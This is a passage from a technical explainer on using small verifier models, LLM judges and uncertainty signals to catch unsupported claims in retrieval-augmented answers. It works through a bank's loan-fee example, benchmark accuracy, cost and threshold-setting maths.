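Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) adapted the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck to finance in *FISCAL*. They took numerical claims from financial documents, then altered the documents so that the claims were no longer supported. Some alterations changed a value or date slightly, while others moved a figure to the wrong year or company, deleted the evidence or inserted a conflicting detail. They also had a model paraphrase the claims. The checker recognised 85% of supported claims when its training included those paraphrases, but only 53% when it did not, so learning to accept accurate rewording was as important as learning to spot errors. A bank could use the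 same approach on its own loan terms, generating mistakes much like claim 3.

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write a short rationale before its verdict. For claim 3, it might write that the passage gives a fee of 0.5% for the last 12 months, not zero. A version trained to give only the verdict was about 20 percentage points less accurate. Very short rationales tended to occur when the model wrongly accepted a claim because it reused the document's words, which is the main danger with claim 3, while very long ones tended to occur when the model was too cautious. Rao and colleagues note that length may not be the cause, since harder claims also need longer rationales.

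### Marking the unsupported words

A tagger skips the claim-splitting step and labels the answer word by word. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) builds one on ModernBERT, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The tagger takes the passages, question and answer as one sequence and gives each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported. It flags any token above 0.5 and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into a span. In the bank's draft, it would ideally flag a single span covering "doesn't apply".

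Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 model-written responses in which people had marked the hallucinated words. In one example, the source passage explains that the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The model wrote "highest 75%", and the annotators marked just those two words. A sentence-level checker could reject that sentence, but it wouldn't show which words were wrong.

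The tagger also processes the whole answer at once, so pronouns such as "it" don't have to be resolved first. It is small, with 150 or 396 million parameters depending on the version, and can process 30 to 60 examples a second on one graphics processor. Its first release could read only 4,096 tokens at a time, including the passages, so a long contract would need splitting. Later versions cover seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic by training on answers with errors inserted by a language model.

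### Asking an LLM judge

The bank can also give an LLM judge the passage and claim 3 and ask whether the passage supports the claim, yes or no. A "no" is enough to hold the answer, but it doesn't distinguish a clear error from a borderline case. For a finer score, the system can use the probability the judge gave to "yes" before it produced a word. Sharma and colleagues use this score for their finance checker, which also answers with a single word.

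The model may divide its probability among "Yes", "yes" and other variants. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024), a family of models trained to check the inputs and outputs of other models, adds up the variants of each answer among the 20 likeliest tokens:

score = total for "yes" ÷ (total for "yes" + total for "no")

If the probabilities of the variants of "yes" total 0.10 and those of "no" total 0.75, the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.12. *HIVE* (2026) does something similar when the judge writes a structured report, using the probabilities at the point where the model fills in the decision field with a 0 or a 1.

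Whether a high score is good or bad depends on what the verifier is asked to judge. Granite Guardian is prompted to judge whether a risk is present, so "yes" indicates a problem, whereas a high HHEM score indicates that the answer is consistent with its source. A bank that swapped one for the other without reversing the scale would release the answers it meant to hold.

### Combining the scores

The three claims now have scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.12. The release gate needs one score for the whole answer, and the rule used to combine the claim scores can determine whether the customer sees the mistake. The table also shows how the same rules score longer answers.

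| Rule | The bank's answer | 20 claims: 19 at 0.95, one at 0.12 | 20 claims, all at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier withholds the bank's answer if it uses the lowest score or the product, but releases it if it uses the mean, because the two good claims offset the bad one. The problem gets worse as the answer gets longer. With 20 claims, the mean is 0.91, so the error would pass even a threshold of 0.9.

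People do use the mean, sometimes in a less obvious form. The LLM judge in *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, marks each claim as supported or not and reports the share that are supported, which is the mean of ones and zeros. The bank's answer would score 0.67. This is a reasonable way to measure how faithful a model is on average, but a bad rule for deciding whether to release a particular answer.

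The product of the claim scores would be the probability that every claim is supported if the scores were accurate probabilities and the claims went wrong independently. But the product falls with every added claim. Twenty claims with scores of 0.95 give a product of 0.36, so the gate would hold an answer in which no single claim looked suspicious. If the scores were accurate, holding the answer would be correct, since at least one of the 20 claims would probably be wrong. If the scores are only a rough ranking, the product mostly penalises length.

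The simplest rule for a bank is to use the lowest score, and several systems use a version of it. When Tang and colleagues split sentences into facts, they accept a sentence only if every fact passes. Zhang and colleagues improved HHEM's results on summaries by failing the whole summary if any segment scored low. Jia and colleagues give an answer the risk score of its riskiest name or number. They also repeat the check after small changes, such as stripping punctuation or removing the strongest piece of evidence, and consider the lowest level of support. They reason that real support should survive such changes, while a coincidental match often won't.

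With the lowest-score rule, the chance of a false alarm still grows with the length of the answer. The rule also treats an answer with one doubtful claim the same as an answer with ten. This hardly matters for deciding whether to release an answer, but it may matter for deciding whether to repair it.

### From a score to an action

The gate compares 0.12 with the threshold and holds the answer. Many tools, including MiniCheck and HHEM, use a default threshold of 0.5. Tang and colleagues found that most fact-checkers give scores near 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. Whatever threshold the bank chooses, it should test it on answers not used to make that choice, as HIVE does.

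After the system holds the answer, the customer still wants to know about the fee. The system could delete the third sentence and release the rest. Each remaining claim would be supported, so a verifier that checks only the claims in an answer would not detect the omission. But a customer with ten months left would think her fee was 1%, twice the real figure.

A rewrite would be better here. Shoeibi and colleagues suggest replacing an unsupported part with text that cites the source, and starting again with a new search if there is no support at all. The system already has the evidence, so it can return claim 3 and the passage to the generator and ask for a correction: "In the last 12 months, the fee is 0.5%." The verifier then has to check the new version too, since a rewrite can introduce new errors.

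*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts these steps in a fixed order. If an answer scores too low, the system searches trusted sources for the subject, writes a new answer and checks its claims. If that fails, it searches the open web. If that also fails, it returns an apology instead of an answer. A bank would probably replace the web search with a member of staff, who can read the loan agreement.

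In that design, the system first scores an answer that the model has written from memory, and if the score is high enough, it releases the answer without searching. This saves time on general knowledge, but it would be risky for the bank on questions about its own products, where the system should always check against a document.

Whether or not the gate releases a draft, the system should record the question, the passages, the draft, the score for each claim, the threshold, the model versions and the action taken. The bank needs the held drafts to check how many were correct, and the scores of released answers to work out whether a different threshold would have stopped a mistake.

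### Choosing between several drafts

A verifier can also help choose an answer before it reaches the gate, through *re-ranking*. The generator writes several drafts, the verifier scores each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Shoeibi and colleagues list a related method, rejection sampling, in which the system keeps only the drafts that the evidence supports.

Suppose the generator writes two more replies to the customer. One gives both fees correctly, and its lowest claim score is 0.93. The other says only that she can repay early and that a fee may apply, and its lowest score is 0.97. Re-ranking eliminates the original draft, which scored 0.12, but picks the vague reply over the useful one. A draft with fewer or vaguer claims is less likely to contain one that scores low, so the bank also needs to score usefulness. Granite Guardian, for instance, checks relevance separately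 and is trained for this on answers that come from the document but don't address the question.

The winning draft must still pass the threshold, but each extra draft gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. Suppose the verifier rejects 80% of wrong drafts, and every draft is wrong because the generator misinterprets the terms. A single draft has a 20% chance of passing. With four drafts, if the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The risk also grows if the system generates rewrites until one passes. Drafts from one generator often share the same mistake, so the verifier's errors probably won't be independent and the true figure may be lower. It still seems wise to limit the number of attempts and then send the question to a person.

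### Signals that need no second model

Some methods look for signs of uncertainty in the generator itself. The simplest is to ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, as Kalai and colleagues did with SimpleQA.

*Semantic entropy*, a method that Haque and colleagues credit to Farquhar and colleagues, measures disagreement in meaning rather than wording. The system samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. "There's no charge" and "It's free" would go in one group. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, then

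semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Suppose the bank asks the generator ten times about the fee in the last 12 months. The generator answers that there is no fee six times, 0.5% three times and 1% once. The entropy of these answers is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. A score of 0.90 indicates uncertainty, so the system should hold the answer or check it more carefully.

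*FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the idea to individual facts and treats a fact as more suspect when fewer samples contain it. In the bank's case, claims 1 and 2 might appear in all ten samples and claim 3 in only six, which would suggest that the third sentence is the problem.

Agreement shows only that the generator is consistent. If it misread the passage the same way all ten times, the entropy would be 0 and the answer would still be wrong. Here the majority answer is wrong too, so voting would not help. Sampling also multiplies the compute needed for generation. Two answers mean the same thing if each entails the other, so sorting them into groups is an entailment task, which in practice may require a second model.

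A *probe* is a small classifier that does not need repeated sampling. It uses a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, and is trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. *FactHiddenCheck-Llama2-7B*, which follows a 2023 method by Azaria and Mitchell, takes the 4,096 numbers that the 16th layer of Meta's Llama 2 produces for the last token of a statement and converts them into a probability that the statement is true.

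*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) uses both the generator's hidden states and its yes-or-no judgement of its own answer. One detector estimates from the hidden states whether the answer is true, and another estimates whether the judgement is correct. The two estimates should be logically consistent. For example, if the generator approves its answer and that judgement is correct, the answer must be true.

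A probe takes very little compute to run, but it needs access to the model's hidden states, which a bank usually doesn't have if it rents the model through a developer interface. The bank would also have to retrain the probe whenever it changed generators. And a probe trained to recognise true statements may not help with an overdue change to the fee schedule, since the only evidence of the new fee is in the bank's documents.

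## How accurate are small verifier models?

The verifier in the bank's example judged all three claims correctly, but real verifiers make mistakes. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested two commercial verifiers on 29,320 claims. Each caught about 67% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of the supported ones. Other published results range from nearly perfect to no better than chance, depending on the documents, the kind of error and the scoring method.

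### Balanced accuracy

In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the gate holds 80 of those along with 45 of the 900 correct ones. Its plain accuracy, the share of all answers it judges correctly, is (80 + 855) ÷ 1,000, or 93.5%. A verifier that passed every answer would catch no errors and still score 90%, because 90% of the answers are correct.

Balanced accuracy scores the wrong and the correct answers separately and then averages the two:

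balanced accuracy = (catch rate + (1 − false-alarm rate)) ÷ 2

The gate scores (80% + 95%) ÷ 2, or 87.5%. The verifier that passes everything scores (0% + 100%) ÷ 2, or 50%. A verifier that holds everything or decides at random also scores 50%.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, tested verifiers and general-purpose models on 900 answers from RAGTruth, the human-labelled dataset used to train LettuceDetect. Only 160 of the answers contained hallucinations, so a verifier that passed every answer would be 82.2% accurate. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and balanced accuracy.

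| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM (Vectara) | 110 million | 85.6% | 72.4% | 52% | 7% |
| Lynx (Patronus AI) | 8 billion | 81.1% | 58.9% | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | not published | 80.2% | 61.5% | 33% | 9% |
| o4-mini | not published | 79.6% | 78.5% | 77% | 20% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 56.3% | 67.3% | 84% | 50% |

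Lynx ranks second on accuracy even though it missed three-quarters of the hallucinations, and it would have scored slightly higher if it had passed every answer. MiniCheck caught the most hallucinations but ranks last on accuracy because it also flagged half of the correct answers.

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of missed errors and false alarms, so a bank should ask for both rates separately.

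### The main leaderboard

Tang and colleagues introduced the LLM-AggreFact benchmark along with MiniCheck. It combines 11 datasets of documents, claims and human judgements of whether each document supports the claim. The datasets cover news summaries, meeting transcripts, Wikipedia citations and answers from RAG systems, among other things. The leaderboard averages balanced accuracy across the datasets without weighting them by size, so 358 claims about Wikipedia citations count as much as 16,371 from RAGTruth.

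Hobbs and Hinson list the leading scores as of 15 November 2026. Most of the top models are *decision models*, which answer a closed question with a probability and don't write text. Several companies released models of this type in 2026. The older scores below come from Anulum's *Benchmarks*, a software project's copy of earlier leaderboard results.

| Model | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy |
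|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore (three models combined) | not published | 79.5% |
| Nimble v4 Max (Bespoke Labs) | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 27 billion | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | not published | 78.7% |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | not published | 78.5% |
| Nimble v4 (Bespoke Labs) | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (2024) | 7 billion | 77.4% |
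| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | not published | 77.2% |
| FactCG (2025) | 0.4 billion | 77.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | 8 billion | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | not published | 75.9% |

The best single model is about four times the size of the 2024 MiniCheck and scores two points higher, which is slow progress by the standards of the field. The order of the top models also means little, because Hobbs and Hinson's 95% interval for GauntletScore's result, 78.5% to 80.5%, includes the scores of all five models just below it. Hobbs and Hinson work for Genstrata, the company that built GauntletScore, but they froze the system before the test and ran every test claim once.

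The type of text affects accuracy far more than the choice of model. The leading systems all score around 90% on the REVEAL dataset and around 60% on ExpertQA. On full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, the six best single models score between 64% and 68%. GauntletScore, which breaks each claim into parts and checks them with more than one model, scores 76%. That fits the earlier finding that HHEM misses most errors when it scores a whole summary at once.

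Detectors score even lower on hard cases. On a set of summaries that existing detectors disagreed on, the best detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 62%. Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* how the limits of current detectors led Vectara to consider methods other than HHEM.

### How close small models come to large ones

Small verifier models come very close to the accuracy of a leading general-purpose model on LLM-AggreFact. Hobbs and Hinson tested that model, which they don't name, on a sample of 2,992 claims, and it scored 79.6%. The two low-cost decision models in their system scored 77.9% and 77.3% on the full set. They also cite RAIM, which combines ten judges of 4 to 9 billion parameters each. Across eight tests, RAIM scored about 2.9 points below a leading large judge at roughly a sixty-fourth of the price.

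Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *FaithLens* that their 8-billion-parameter verifier beats GPT-5.2 and o3 on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and one other dataset. They trained it on explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, and kept only examples where DeepSeek's verdict matched the existing label. A small model can evidently learn this one task very well from a larger one, but it may not keep its lead on other material, such as a bank's documents.

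The smallest classifiers do much worse when the test changes. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested models on seven datasets, mostly from a collection that Patronus AI had assembled. They calculated F1 for wrong answers, which is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of flagged answers that are wrong, then did the same for correct answers and averaged the two. HHEM averaged 58, Bespoke-MiniCheck 68, Lynx 77 and o4-mini 83. FactCG, which is level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, also averaged 58. The two tests use different measures, but FactCG's drop to HHEM's level probably means it has learned a good deal about the kind of text in LLM-AggreFact.

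Letting a model reason before its verdict raised scores more than using a larger model did. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 65 when it answered directly and 77 when it wrote out its reasoning first. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74 when it answered directly. Liu, Yang and colleagues then trained the small model on synthetic errors, which raised its average to 80, above GPT-4.1 (75) but below o4-mini. In the FaithLens tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained almost eight points from reasoning.

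### Financial filings

The most worrying results for a bank come from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. Many of the questions require a calculation. In the version used by Liu, Yang and colleagues, half of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so plain and balanced accuracy are the same.

| Model | Accuracy on FinanceBench |
|---|---|
| FactCG | 49.5% |
| HHEM | 50.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | 54.7% |
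| Qwen3-4B, answering directly | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.2% |
| Lynx | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 88.9% |

HHEM and FactCG did about as well as guessing. A likely reason is that a filing may give revenue for two years while the answer gives the growth rate, so the correct figure appears nowhere in the source. A classifier that compares the two texts in a single pass can't work through the calculation. The 4-billion-parameter model could do so once it was able to reason, and it gained 25 points. Some small verifiers therefore seem able to handle financial figures, but the very small classifiers that do well on news summaries are a poor choice for them.

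In *PHANTOM*, Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) test hallucination detection on longer filings. They started with questions, short extracts and answers, some correct and some hallucinated, which human annotators validated. They then expanded the extracts to various lengths and varied the position of the relevant passage. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives more detail. The extracts are about 500 tokens long and come from four types of US filing, including annual reports and fund prospectuses. Llama-3.3-70B wrote both the correct and the hallucinated answers. The expanded versions surround each extract with up to 30,000 tokens of real filing text.

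Ji and colleagues found that models without special training struggled on long documents and that training open models on PHANTOM data helped. Thrift (2026) gives some of the scores in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a summary on the blog of the accounting site Beancount.io. Qwen3-30B reached an F1 of 0.88 with reasoning and 0.85 without, ahead of every proprietary model in the test. Qwen-2.5-7B did only slightly better than chance. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest F1, 0.92, but it also wrote the test answers.

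These scores may overstate how well the models read filings. Chen, Zhu and Wang examined 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM and found that the hallucinated answers averaged 77 words and the correct ones 35. The shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words, while at least half of the correct ones had 25 or fewer. A rule that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would catch every hallucination and pass at least half of the correct answers, without looking at the filing. Its balanced accuracy would be at least 75% and its F1 at least 0.80. A model that scores 0.85 on data like this could be relying heavily on answer length, particularly if it was trained on PHANTOM.

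Chen, Zhu and Wang then generated new hallucinations of nine kinds and gave them to an LLM judge. It missed 5% of invented regulatory claims and 7% of wrong numbers, but 38% of reasoning errors and 47% of hallucinations in PHANTOM's original style. Surprisingly, it was generally better at catching small edits than answers that differed greatly from the correct one. Their improved judge got 95.6% of its verdicts right, up from 80.2%. But its instructions let it compare each answer with the correct one, which a bank wouldn't have. And flagging every answer would have scored 89%, because 3,654 of the 4,086 test answers were hallucinated.

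*FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested six kinds of detector on 755 labelled examples based on annual reports. The best had an F1 between 0.82 and 0.86 when the supporting material was clean. The systems in this test also received facts from a knowledge graph, a database of links between companies, people and figures. Chen, Zhu and Wang report that adding irrelevant or wrong entries from that database sharply reduced most detectors' agreement with the human labels, and that LLM judges tended to rely on the database over the text. A bank that feeds its verifier records from several systems could have the same problem.

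*K-FinHallu* (2026), a Korean benchmark for financial chat, points out that existing financial tests also mostly leave out errors that arise when a model loses track of earlier messages or of what a word like "it" refers to. A verifier that scores well on single questions may do worse later in a customer conversation.

### Long documents

Some of the loss on long documents occurs because many small verifiers can read only a limited amount of text, so they miss any evidence beyond that limit. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) compares a verifier that reads up to 32,000 tokens with one that reads up to 8,000. On long documents, the first caught 55% of hallucinations and the second 6%. The first still missed almost half, even though it read the whole document.

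Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that detectors did worse even on moderately long source texts. They built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. A 7-billion-parameter detector that they trained on labelled examples had an F1 of 0.73 when the source had fewer than 1,000 characters and 0.50 when it had more than 5,000, which is only a few pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as an LLM judge, fell less, from 0.71 to 0.62.

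Chen, Zhu and Wang found no such decline in their tests on filings, where the judge missed between 19% and 24% of hallucinations at every length. The results may differ because of the models or the way each team produced its errors. Giving a small verifier a few relevant passages is safer than giving it the whole document, provided the search has found the right ones.

### Artificial errors and current generators

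Many test sets, like MiniCheck's training data, rely on artificial errors, which can leave traces that a detector learns to recognise. TRIVIA+ contains only errors that models made on their own, and Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the same detectors on it, on RAGTruth and on HaluEval, whose wrong answers came from a model with instructions to produce them. They report F1, which partly depends on how common hallucinations are in each set. Their figures imply these balanced accuracies:

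| Test | Source of the errors | Trained 7-billion model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | A model asked to write wrong answers | 99.6% | 82% |
| RAGTruth | Models' ordinary answers | 81% | 83% |
| TRIVIA+ | Models' ordinary answers | 74% | 77% |

The trained model was almost perfect on HaluEval and lost 19 points or more on natural errors. The judge, which had no training on HaluEval, did about as well on RAGTruth as on HaluEval. So the artificial errors were easier for a detector that had already seen thousands like them, but apparently not for every detector. A bank that trains a verifier on its own synthetic mistakes and tests it on more of the same will therefore probably overestimate its accuracy. This also bears on Zhang and colleagues' results for HHEM, which came from HaluEval too. Even there, HHEM had a catch rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of 21% on summaries, which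 gives a balanced accuracy of just 56%.

Benchmarks of natural errors can become outdated. The datasets in LLM-AggreFact and the generators used for TRIVIA+ date from 2024 or earlier, so the 2026 leaderboard measures how well new verifiers catch older models' mistakes. Newer models may make fewer obvious errors, and the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

*HALLMARK* (2026), one of the few tests with a more recent generator, supports this worry. It measures how well language models detect fabricated citations. Two of the models caught 87% to 94% of the fakes made by altering real references, but only 72% to 73% of those GPT-5.1 had written. GPT-5.1 caught 66% of its own fakes. The test included only 90 fakes written by GPT-5.1, and checking whether a reference exists is a different task from comparing a claim with a passage. Still, a bank that runs a 2026 generator should treat published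 catch rates as optimistic until it has tested the verifier on that generator's errors.

### Errors in the human labels

All of these scores rely on people having labelled the answers correctly. According to Si and colleagues, Seo and colleagues, who also developed ClearCheck, reviewed LLM-AggreFact and found that 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label.

If a share *e* of labels is wrong at random, a verifier whose true accuracy is *a* will appear to have an accuracy of

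*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

A verifier is marked correct when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues in effect tested this by flipping 15% of the labels in TRIVIA+ at random. The measured accuracy of one LLM judge fell from 73.8% to 65.6%. Adding the two cases together gives a predicted accuracy of 66.7% (0.738 × 0.85 + 0.262 × 0.15).

With 6.6% of labels wrong, a perfect verifier would score 93.4%. If it also agreed with the labels on only half of the ambiguous examples, it would score about 89%. The leaders' 79.5% is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks. If the ambiguous examples are ignored, the formula gives the leaders a true accuracy of about 84%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that label errors are random and equally common among supported and unsupported claims. Annotators probably make most of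 their mistakes on difficult claims, where verifiers also make more mistakes. Only 1.7 points separate the best single model from the sixth-best, so correcting the labels could easily change the order.

Long documents are hard for people as well. In the training rounds for TRIVIA+, individual annotators were correct about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were correct 89% of the time. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore collected up to six judgements for each sentence. If a bank has only one employee label each answer in its test set, the labels may be less accurate than the verifier being tested.

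Labels from a language model are cheaper than human labels but can be seriously misleading. When Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced the human labels with a language model's verdicts, the F1 of a judge that had seen a few examples rose from 0.69 to 0.93, even though the judge hadn't improved. The new score mostly measured how often language models agree with one another.

### Speed and cost

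HHEM can run on an ordinary computer. Zhang and colleagues report that it needs less than 600 megabytes of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds to process 2,000 tokens without a graphics processor. It judged their test set of 1,000 answers in ten minutes, while a method that searched for evidence and reasoned in several stages took about eight hours. The slower method's balanced accuracy was about the same as HHEM's on questions and roughly ten points higher on summaries.

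The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck needs a graphics processor. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports that each check takes about 200 milliseconds, or under 100 with optimisation. At the slower speed, checking 20 claims one after another would take four seconds, which a customer would notice, but a bank can run many checks at once. Developers can also shrink a finished model by removing redundant layers. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes how researchers cut Granite Guardian from 8 billion parameters to 5 billion this way. The smaller version ran 1.4 times as fast with no loss of accuracy.

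In Liu, Yang and colleagues' tests, reasoning made their 4-billion-parameter model take 1.8 times as long. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 2.2 times as long as the small one. For financial questions, reasoning looks well worth the extra time.

The difference in price is larger. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, when the leaderboard opened in 2024, a full run cost up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model on the tester's own machines. That is about a third of a cent per claim with GPT-4 and a hundredth of that with the small model. More recently, Si and colleagues reported that one set of checks cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and $0.10 with FaithLens. The saving is small for a law firm that checks a few dozen memos a day but large for a help desk that checks every claim in a million answers.

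A bank could use cheap verifiers first and an expensive one only for doubtful claims, as GauntletScore does. Its two cheap models accepted a claim without the expensive model when both were confident it was supported, and they were right on 98.7% of those claims. But those claims were only 20% of the total, so the expensive model still had to check about 80%.

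## How far does a verifier lower the error rate that reaches users?

The number of errors that reach users depends on how often the generator is wrong, as well as on the verifier's catch rate and false-alarm rate.

### The residual error rate

Let *p* be the share of the generator's answers that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The gate releases a wrong answer when the verifier misses it, which happens to a share *p*(1 − *c*) of all answers. It releases a correct answer when the verifier raises no false alarm, which happens to a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The two shares add up to the yield, so

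residual error rate = *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose a bank's assistant writes 10,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong, and the verifier flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. It holds back 400 of the 500 wrong answers and 950 of the 9,500 correct ones. Customers receive the other 8,650 answers, 86.5% of the total, and 100 of those (1.2%) are wrong. Of the 1,350 answers held back, only 30% were wrong.

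The table repeats the calculation for better generators with the same verifier.

| Wrong before checking | Wrong answers released | All answers released | Residual error rate | Answers held | Share of held answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 8,650 | 1.2% | 1,350 | 30% |
| 1% | 20 | 8,930 | 0.2% | 1,070 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 8,993 | 0.02% | 1,007 | 0.8% |

As the generator improves, a larger share of the verifier's alarms are false. Staff who review the held answers find an error in about one in three at first, then in one in thirteen, then in one in 126. The number of answers they review barely falls, because nearly all of them are false alarms and the number of correct answers hardly changes. A bank that upgrades its generator but keeps the old verifier settings will therefore pay much more for each error it stops.

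It helps to look at the ratio of wrong to correct answers, because the verifier simply multiplies it:

wrong ÷ correct after checking = (wrong ÷ correct before checking) × (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

The verifier in the example has a multiplier of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or 0.22. The two commercial verifiers that Hobbs and Hinson tested had a catch rate of 67% and a false-alarm rate of 11%, which gives a multiplier of about 0.37. If each answer were a single claim, that would lower a 5% error rate to 1.9%. A verifier that only guesses has equal catch and false-alarm rates, so its multiplier is 1. HHEM performs roughly this way on questions about company filings, so it would hold many answers without making the released ones more accurate.

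False alarms mostly affect the yield. Cutting them from 10% to 1% in the first example would lower the residual error rate only from 1.2% to 1.1% but raise the yield from 86.5% to 95%.

The table probably understates the residual error rates of the better generators, since it uses an 80% catch rate for every generator. If a better generator's remaining errors are harder to spot and the catch rate drops to 50%, the residual error rate in the second row is 0.6% instead of 0.2%.

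### Setting the threshold from costs

Holding an answer costs an employee's time and makes the customer wait. Releasing a wrong one usually costs more. If an answer has a chance *q* of being wrong, releasing it costs *q* times the cost of an error on average, so the bank should hold it when

*q* > cost of holding an answer ÷ cost of a released error

If a review costs £2 and a released error costs £40 in complaints and refunds, the bank should hold any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the score is the probability that an answer is right, the threshold should be 0.95. The common default of 0.5 would make sense only if a released error cost twice as much as a review.

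The rule assumes that the reviewer corrects every error in a held answer. If the reviewer catches only half of them, holding an answer is half as useful, and the cutoff doubles to 10%. A wrong mortgage fee also does more harm than a wrong opening time, so it would be sensible to set different cutoffs for different kinds of questions.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, credits this kind of rule to earlier statistical work, beginning with Chow in 1970. The rule requires scores that are *calibrated*, meaning that about 95% of the answers with a score of 0.95 are right. Kotte tested six open models on eight datasets and found that their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident on the tasks where they performed worst. Most of these scores came from the generator itself, such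 as the probabilities it gave its own words. A separate verifier may do better, but a bank can't assume that it will.

The bank can correct the scores against human checks by replacing each score with the share of answers in its band that turned out to be right. This is hard at the top of the scale. If a released error costs £400, the cutoff is a 0.5% chance of error, and it takes thousands of human checks to tell a band with 0.5% errors from one with 1%. Fact-checkers also tend to score near 0 or 1, so their scores do little to separate doubtful answers from safe ones.

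Calibration also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a developer calibrated a verifier on a test set in which half of the answers were wrong. In the bank's traffic, only 5% are. If right and wrong answers otherwise look the same as in the test set, then

odds of error in use = odds of error in the test set × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

A score of 0.5 meant a 50% chance of error in the test set, but at the bank it means a 5% chance. That is also the cutoff in the £2 and £40 example, so the default threshold would be about right there by luck. If the bank then moved to a generator that was wrong 1% of the time, the same score would mean a 1% chance of error, and the bank would spend £2 holding that answer to avoid an expected loss of 40p.

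### Conformal guarantees

A bank might start with a target, such as 90% of its answers containing no false claim, instead of starting with costs. Conformal methods choose a threshold from such a target and are proven to meet it under certain conditions.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the idea to text. Their system splits an answer into claims, scores each claim, deletes those below a threshold and merges the rest into a shorter answer. To set the threshold, people first label the claims in the answers to a set of calibration questions. For each question, the system finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, and continues to do so at any stricter setting. With *n* questions and a permitted failure rate α, it sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

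(*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 questions and α at 10%, the chosen threshold is the 90th lowest. If the next customer's question is the same sort as the other 99, the threshold it requires is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking. So there is a 90% chance that it requires a threshold no higher than the 90th, in which case nothing false remains in the answer.

The proof holds for scores of any quality, even random ones, but with random scores the system would have to delete nearly everything to be safe. The proof does assume *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the calibration questions and the new question could have come in any order from the same source.

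Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, now an old model, with 50 inputs from each of three datasets. Deleting about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies raised the share with no false claims from under a third to roughly 80%. On questions people had typed into a search engine, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 93%. The filtered answers are less detailed. For example, a paragraph on the Romanian historian Zamfir Ralli-Arbore shrank to his dates, nationality, home region and the fact that he was a political activist.

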